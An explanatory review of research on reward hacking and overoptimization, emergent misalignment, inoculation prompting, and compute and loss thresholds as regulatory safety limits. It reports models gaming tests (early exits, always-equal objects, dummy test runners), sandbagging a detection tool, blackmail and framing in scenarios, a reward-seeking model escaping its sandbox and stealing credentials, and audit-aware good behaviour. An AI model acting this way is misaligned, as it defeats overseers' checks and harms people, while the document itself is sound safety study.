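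The law added the shape of the curve and how its peak moves as reward models get larger, but it did little to support the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so they set it to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. Their training algorithm, PPO, also discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy. This seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why.

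Aouad and colleagues wrote in 2026 that research on overoptimization had produced a "consensus recipe", a fixed limit on how far a policy may move from its reference. Theory played a smaller role than this suggests, because OpenAI was already penalizing such movement three years before the law was published. Companies also can't easily use the law's constants to set the limit for a real product, because fitting them requires a gold model, which a company that trains on human preferences doesn't have.

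### Making the reward model harder to exploit

Other responses tried to improve the proxy. One was to use an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and training uses their average or lowest score. An answer that exploits a flaw in one model will often score badly with the others. Coste and others tested ensembles in 2023 with Gao's gold-model design. Eisenstein and others found in the same year that ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

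Ensembles of reward models might fall short because models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share mistakes. Suppose a reward model's error has the same variance as the gold reward, so that half of any apparent gain is real. Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises the real share of the gain to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. But if half of the error variance comes from a mistake that all the models share, such as a liking for long answers, the real share is only 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.125), or 62%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%.

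Researchers also merged several reward models into one network by averaging their weights, which takes less compute than running them all. Constrained optimization instead stops rewarding a score once it passes the level where it no longer tracks quality. Researchers first have to find that level through measurements like Gao's.

Between rounds of training Llama 2 in 2023, Meta collected new comparisons of answers from the latest version of the model. Gao's formula suggests that this should help, but Meta did it because a reward model becomes less accurate on answers unlike the ones it learned from, which a developer can observe without any formula.

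### Rewards that a program can check

In January 2025, DeepSeek left learned reward models out of the reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1 because of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. It gave rewards by rule instead, for example for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem. This documented decision was based on the observed problem of overoptimization, not on the law. DeepSeek still used reward models for qualities such as helpfulness.

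Several later recipes with checkable rewards, including DAPO, dropped the KL penalty. The theory gives some support for this. The penalty makes sense when the reward gets less reliable as answers become less familiar, but a program that checks a number is just as reliable on unfamiliar solutions.

The KL penalty also discourages new skills as well as new ways to cheat. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a policy that always solves it must have a KL divergence from the reference model of at least log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, on that problem. The same minimum applies to a policy that always cheats, if the reference model would stumble on the cheat once in a million attempts.

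In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute on programming tasks with known loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. The researchers tried penalty strengths of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to cheat at most settings, and a weaker penalty made them learn to cheat faster.

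This is unsurprising, because passing the tests earned 4 points, while the penalty for a move of 13.8 nats at a strength of 0.02 is only about 0.28. The comparison is rough because the algorithm rescales rewards, but cancelling the reward would take a strength of about 0.29. A penalty that strong would also discourage honest solutions that the reference model rarely finds.

The penalty may even make cheating harder to notice. In one pair of runs, the model with the higher penalty more often worked on an honest solution in its visible reasoning and then submitted a cheat. Golechha and colleagues did not treat this as established because they had not repeated it in enough runs.

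Some developers still train with learned rewards, so they still face the older problem of overoptimization. For example, Kimi K2.5's developers used generative reward models, which are language models that grade answers, to judge qualities such as helpfulness and relevance. This detail is from the Chinese model's technical report, as quoted in a reader's comment under Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026).

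### Closing loopholes in the tasks

Checkable rewards move the weak point from the reward model to the checking program. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives examples from tasks in which the model has to fix a bug in a software project. The model could install a newer version of the software, read the corrected code, and pass the tests without working out the fix itself.

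Xiaomi's engineers added training data about such behavior before reinforcement learning and removed leaks from the tasks. They then had a separate "hack agent" search for loopholes in the training environments, each of which consists of a task and the software that runs and scores it. They closed the loopholes it found and repeated the search until it found no successful exploit in any environment. They also audited the environments throughout training.

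Such auditing can take a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers checked their environments before training, but increasingly capable models tested them more seriously by trying to maximize the reward. The developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One public environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct repair in the project's edit history. A MiMo coding environment left reference solutions where the model could reach them, though the hack agent may not have screened that environment.

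These measures repair the reward, whereas a KL limit leaves the faulty reward in place and restricts how far training can exploit it. Both developers now repair the reward as a routine part of training, but the formulas for overoptimization contributed little to this practice.

### When cheating spreads

Overoptimization curves measure how much quality a model loses on the task it trains for. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic asked what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. Golechha and colleagues, who repeated the work with open models, describe two versions of the experiment. In one, a prompt described possible hacks to the model. In the other, the model first trained on synthetic documents about the hacks, such as invented news articles and blog posts.

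The model then trained on programming tasks from Anthropic's training runs that allowed these hacks. One hack exited the program early with the code that signals success. Another returned an object that counts as equal to any answer the test checks for.

The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in other ways, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims, though nobody had trained it to deceive. When researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. Later training on human feedback improved its behavior in chat but not in programming.

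Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Anthropic's explanation is that the model has learned to associate cheating with other bad behavior, so training that rewards cheating strengthens the other behavior too. If this explanation is right, telling the model that the shortcut is allowed should break the association, while forbidding it more firmly would backfire, because a model that cheats anyway would learn to defy an instruction. A developer who knew only that cheating spreads would probably choose the firmer prohibition.

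Anthropic's results were consistent with this. When the prompt allowed hacking, the model still learned to cheat but misbehaved far less in other situations. It misbehaved more when the prompt strictly warned against hacking.

The method is called inoculation prompting, and two papers with that title had introduced it a month earlier. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added instructions such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to training examples. In four settings, models fine-tuned on these examples learned less of the unwanted behavior. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues began each training example with a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then left the instruction out when they tested the model.

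The prompt can be very effective at confining the cheating itself to attempts that include it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated in nearly 100% of training attempts with such a prompt and almost never without it. They may simply have learned to cheat when the prompt is present, which would not require them to regard cheating any differently.

### Mixed results in other models

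Other groups have had uneven success in reproducing the spread:

| Experiment | Models | Did misbehavior spread? | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Yes | Permission prevented it |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | In some runs | Unclear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS | Almost never | A warning did not cause it |

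In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct solution would fail. Hints in the prompt described two ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt. Jose and Stastny then combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. Two of the measures came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role.

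The five runs without protection ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. When the prompt described reward hacking as "aligned behavior in this case", the models cheated but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. This result is good independent support for inoculation prompting, though it comes from one model and a short training run.

Golechha and colleagues found less consistent effects. In the version with prompted hints, their most affected models misbehaved in 4.0% to 6.4% of tests overall. In the version with synthetic documents, a small Olmo model reached 12.8%. It framed the colleague in 65% of attempts, but a second run of the same model did so in 39%. They also compared six prompts with one run each. Models trained with inoculation prompts showed the most misalignment in the blackmail and framing scenarios, the opposite of Anthropic's result. One run per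 prompt is too few to draw a firm conclusion, and these runs included a KL penalty, which may have reduced the spread.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS and Kimi on a more varied set of tasks, with no synthetic documents and no KL penalty, and found that cheating on the tasks led to almost no misalignment elsewhere. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet after training, both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed the blackmail test, as it had before training.

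They also tried to cause the spread by adding a prompt that called cheating evil. Reward fell briefly, then recovered as the models went back to cheating, and scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed. This doesn't fit well with the association account, which predicts that cheating despite such a warning should make the models more misaligned.

Yudelson and Ivanov showed that the models weren't immune by fine-tuning them on bad examples instead, which made both broadly misaligned. Their best guess is that reinforcement learning taught the models a collection of tricks and not a general character. They also suggest that synthetic documents may lead a model to see reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. Jose and Stastny saw misalignment spread without such documents, though their prompt did describe the hacks.

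One reader commented that several earlier attempts to produce the spread had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published experiments make the spread look more common than it is.

### Association or pursuit of reward

A rival explanation is that the model learns to pursue the score and does harm only where harm raises the score. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, tested this at Anthropic by training a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when a grader would reward it. The original model never made unauthorized attacks.

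The model appeared aligned when no grader was present or when misbehaving would not raise its score. If cheating had given the model a generally bad character, the model should also have misbehaved without a grader. Qi and colleagues also found no evidence of the research sabotage that Anthropic had reported in the 2025 experiment. Both explanations could still be right, for different models or different ways of teaching the hacks.

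*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides further evidence of reward seeking. It used synthetic documents to change what models believed a grader would reward, then measured how much their behavior changed to match. Models trained to hack followed the grader more than the original models did, even though the documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned. This increase was larger in GPT-OSS than in Kimi K2.5.

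Cheating can also spread from one kind to another. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game programming tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming the tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. Either explanation could account for both results.

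Jose and Stastny tested the association account more directly. If the association causes the spread, a model that already considers cheating harmless should be safe without a special prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when the researchers argued against it, and approved more of its own cheating.

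It still became more misaligned. The four runs that began with these documents ended with scores between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than the scores of the five ordinary cheating runs. If the documents made no difference, all four would score above all five by chance once in 126 times.

Researchers then trained models on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views. Models that learned to cheat after this training adopted those views. So associations can affect what else a model learns when it learns to cheat, as Anthropic's explanation requires, but the documents added new associations more easily than they overrode old ones. A model's statements about cheating are also a poor predictor of what it will learn from cheating.

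### Inoculation prompting in production

Anthropic used inoculation prompts before the papers that named the method came out. According to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic has used them since training Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The prompts cover a significant part of its coding environments, including the ones most open to hacking.

This is clear documentary evidence that research on reward hacking changed how a developer trains its models. Anthropic measured the benefit of the prompts directly, and that would justify using them even if the association account turned out to be wrong.

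The system card also reports how often recent models cheated. Some of the tests used programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly:

| Model | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | Sample of training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 45% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% | 1% |

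Cheating in training became rarer, but these figures can't show whether inoculation helped. Anthropic had adopted inoculation before training any of these models, and it is meant to limit the effect of cheating on a model's other behavior, not to reduce the cheating.

One of the production prompts encouraged Claude to maximize its performance on objective grading criteria. Under the association account, asking for this behavior makes it innocent. But if the danger is that models learn to pursue the score, it is less clear whether asking them to do so in training limits the habit or gives them practice at it.

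The protection may also depend on the wording of later prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained with inoculation prompts behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one from training. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger the misbehavior. The effect was smaller but still present when models trained on their own outputs, as they normally do in reinforcement learning.

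Diluting bad examples with good ones also left misalignment that a developer running only standard tests would have missed. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in a code format.

*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026) found that simple inoculation prompts failed on a dataset of more realistic hacks. A more specific prompt might work, but the developer would have to know in advance how the model would cheat.

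Anthropic's production models have since caused real incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company described three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth in which a model took unauthorized actions on the live internet. It blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Qi and colleagues tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training was a plausible contributor. They recommended attacking training environments to find loopholes, monitoring training, and using inoculation to limit the damage from any reward hacking those measures miss.

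Penalizing the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, let the model learn from detected hacks but confined that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This also prevented some hacks that the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. They have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

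## Training loss and compute as safety limits

A law on testing or reporting AI models has to define which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly done this by the amount of computation used in training, based on scaling laws. More computation lowers the loss, and models with a lower loss can usually do more, so the number of training operations should roughly indicate a model's abilities.

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, using the formula C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Nobody can predict before training whether the model will be able to break into a computer network.

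### Thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, counting fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pretraining. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act's preamble justifies the rule on the grounds that the amount of computation used in training was, when the Act took effect, one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold, or move the threshold as algorithms improve.

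President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about the training, their safety tests and how they protected the weights. The order listed the abilities that worried its drafters, such as help with making weapons, but didn't explain why it chose 10^26. That figure was to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

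California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about Anthropic's loss data. Training Llama 3's largest model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

### Effective compute in company policies

A fixed count ignores better training methods. Companies tried to correct for this with effective compute, the amount of computation that an older recipe would have needed to produce an equally good model. One way to estimate it is to read a scaling law backward, from loss to computation. With the refitted Chinchilla constants and the best split between size and data, the loss above the unavoidable minimum E falls as

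L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β)) = C^−0.178

Multiplying C by 4 cuts this excess loss by 22%. A new recipe that achieves the same cut without extra computation therefore also counts as a fourfold increase. The early company policies called for new safety tests at these intervals:

| Policy | Growth in effective compute | Equivalent cut in excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 12% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 22% |
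| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 27% |

The last column applies the Chinchilla formula and doesn't come from the policies. OpenAI said it aimed to catch any significant change in ability. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wanted a warning before a model reached a dangerous level, so Anthropic also set its warning levels below the dangerous ones. Both companies also called for new tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress, so they evidently expected gains that effective compute wouldn't measure. All three companies have since rewritten their policies.

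### Why the count lost its meaning

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much training methods improved between 2019 and 2025. They combined public model recipes and datasets from each year, trained models with up to 10^19 operations, and compared their scores on fairly easy tests. Better data cut the computation needed for the same result by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the computation used in 2019. If the gain also held at large scale, a result that once took 10^26 operations would take 2.3 × 10^24, but experiments this small can't show that it does.

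Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the first scaling laws at OpenAI, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In December 2026 he disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations. Computation would still matter, because developers also use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

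Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers tenfold, to 10^25. Patel and Han measured progress of about 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate the reduction would offset less than four years of progress.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the link between computation and ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Legal thresholds can include the operations used for reinforcement learning, but a scaling law fitted to pretraining can't predict how much ability those operations will add.

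### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

If computation no longer predicts ability well, regulators could measure the loss itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's base models, meaning the models before reinforcement learning, on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, take the probability the model gave it, then average the negative natural logarithms. Reversing the logarithm gives a typical probability for the correct token:

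| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The first two figures are approximate readings by Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, and the rest are from 机器之心.

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. A good predictor can store text in little space by giving likely tokens short codes, and at a log-perplexity of 0.761 each token takes about 1.1 bits. He argues that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better compression, and expects more of them at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, where the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50%.

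He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. As an example of such progress, he gave a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for bad behavior in a model's written reasoning. He did not propose 0.68 or 0.70 as the limit.

Loss has some advantages as a safety limit. It is a single number that doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and it can indicate abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model may learn to use its abilities in dangerous ways.

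### What the loss data show

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the independent AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 12 of 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

An ordinary scaling law doesn't predict this, because if computation grows by the same factor every year, the excess loss shrinks by the same percentage each year and the drops should get smaller. If the faster rate continued from the November model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 would take almost two and a half years.

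AI may be speeding up the research, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once, along with computing power it had not been able to use. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were almost three years apart.

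A backlog at OpenAI is probably not the whole explanation, because loss also began to fall faster at Anthropic. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 to 0.279 between March 2023 and February 2025, or about 0.018 a year, and from 0.250 to 0.225 between April and November 2026, or about 0.043 a year. The recent rate is 2.4 times the earlier one, a much smaller increase than OpenAI's, and it is somewhat exaggerated because the 0.225 figure is for an unreleased model.

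The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how the company measured it, since newer models train on more code and the test text is code. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small. He also reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so this alone can't explain a break in 2026.

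Improvements in loss have sped up, but METR found no comparable acceleration in abilities as measured by Epoch's index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which would affect test scores but not loss. Nobody can yet say how much a given drop in loss will improve a model's abilities.

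### Different tokenizers

Companies split text into tokens differently, and loss per token depends on token length. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a common limit than they are.

The remedy is to divide by the length of the text:

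loss per byte = loss per token × (number of tokens/number of bytes)

Suppose two models read a file of 1,200,000 bytes. Model A splits it into 300,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.76 per token. Model B splits it into 400,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.57 per token. The results are

A: 0.76 × 300,000/1,200,000 = 0.19 nats per byte

B: 0.57 × 400,000/1,200,000 = 0.19 nats per byte

Models A and B predict the file equally well, but a limit of 0.70 nats per token would stop B and allow A. A fair limit for both would be 0.175 nats per byte, which is 0.70 nats per token for A and 0.525 for B. (Dividing nats by log 2, or 0.693, converts them to bits, so 0.19 nats is 0.27 bits.)

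OpenAI staff replied that the post was not a specific proposal and that the adjustment would be easy. But the conversion makes losses comparable only when they are measured on the same text, and OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

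### Making the loss look worse

A limit on loss would encourage developers to make a model look worse than it is, which is the opposite of what happens when they overoptimize a reward.

Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. A developer could raise the loss less conspicuously by training a model to give a probability of one in a million to some unimportant tokens that make up 1% of the test text. Each of those tokens would have a loss of 13.8, which would raise the average by up to 0.138. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model would then go from 0.732 to about 0.87, and the model would look like GPT-4.5.

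Some changes would be hard to classify as cheating. A developer could change how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining, when the loss normally drops sharply, or train for a goal other than predicting the next token. Kaplan argues that such changes need not harm the model after reinforcement learning, and that they cost almost nothing because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To make a finished model score badly on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

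Larsen and colleagues answer that auditors could read the training code and data and briefly train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They expect auditors to notice blatant cheating and the industry to amend the standard. Their answer is reasonable for tricks like the missing Z, but less convincing when a developer can defend its choice of training objective on other grounds.

### Gains after pretraining

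In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models show the problem, when scored on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
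| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Epoch's public scores also rank o3 above GPT-4.5. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Three Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most.

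Pachocki had listed this problem himself. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much a limit would still slow progress, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. He adjusted their losses for differences between tokenizers, then predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. By this estimate, progress under a limit would continue at 52% of its current speed, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%.

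That would still be a large slowdown, but the estimate is for a period without a limit. Under a limit, companies would move researchers and computing power to reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. Those AI researchers could probably build even more capable systems without a lower loss.

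Kaplan thinks this shift could also make models less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and a mistake in one reward can teach a model to chase scores. He compared four models that had gone through the same later training. In an automated audit where lower is better, their scores for misaligned behavior improved from Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to Fable 5.2, the most capable:

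| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognized the audit. Stronger base models are also harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch.

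### The unknown floor

Nobody knows how much of the loss on OpenAI's test code is unavoidable, so nobody knows how close a model is to perfect prediction. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable loss if the unavoidable part is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. Loss also doesn't measure what a model can do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

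Larsen and colleagues answer that these problems matter mainly for deciding when to impose a limit. They think developers should slow down now, because security, oversight of AI systems and society's preparations are inadequate. Someone who doesn't share that view would need to know what happens at 0.70 before agreeing to stop there.

### Other ways to slow development

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add three measurements: a model's capability score after all training, its ability to evade its monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside each company would check the results on unreleased models.

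A limit on a capability score covers reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss does not. But the score is available only after a model has acquired abilities that may be dangerous, and it depends on benchmarks that models may soon saturate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a related proposal that companies wait a set number of days after training a more capable model before using it for AI research, to allow time for testing.

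Larsen and colleagues compared a simple version of the loss limit, in which developers train nothing with a lower perplexity for at least a few months, with two other schemes. Each leaves something unused that could cause a burst of progress if the restriction ended, which they call an overhang:

| Scheme | What developers hold back | What builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on loss | Base models that predict text better | Better training algorithms |
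| Compute reallocation | Computing power for capabilities research | Computing power ready to switch back |
| Deployment lag | Use of finished models | Capable models awaiting use |

Under a limit on loss, researchers could keep improving pretraining algorithms without using them in a large run. A rival could steal the improvements, or a company that left the agreement could use them to return quickly to the old trend. This overhang of unused improvements would be somewhat smaller than under a limit on all abilities, because developers could still make progress through post-training.

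Larsen and colleagues consider the loss limit worthwhile but worse than other schemes. Even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare, so the limit is harmful only if the overhang later speeds up progress enough to outweigh that benefit. They would support the limit much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on computation, followed by deployment lags. He doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which would be a problem for any agreement that ends at a safety milestone.

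### What developers have adopted

The compute thresholds in the European Union, California and New York are law. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves. According to 机器之心, both have also committed to having independent evaluators inside the company. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

No developer has adopted a limit on loss. Pachocki's post doesn't specify what the limit would be or who would enforce it. Kaplan's set of measurements, Amodei's waiting period and the lower compute threshold that Anthropic wants are also only proposals.

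Pachocki's proposal relies on the observation that models with a lower loss have usually been more capable. Prediction and compression are mathematically linked, but this doesn't show that better compression must produce a particular ability. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent models, and Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which abilities will appear there. Michaud and colleagues propose that models learn separate skills in order of how often text requires them. An explanation like this could in principle identify which skills models will learn next. But they had difficulty identifying such skills even in small language models, and no developer has used their theory to set a limit.
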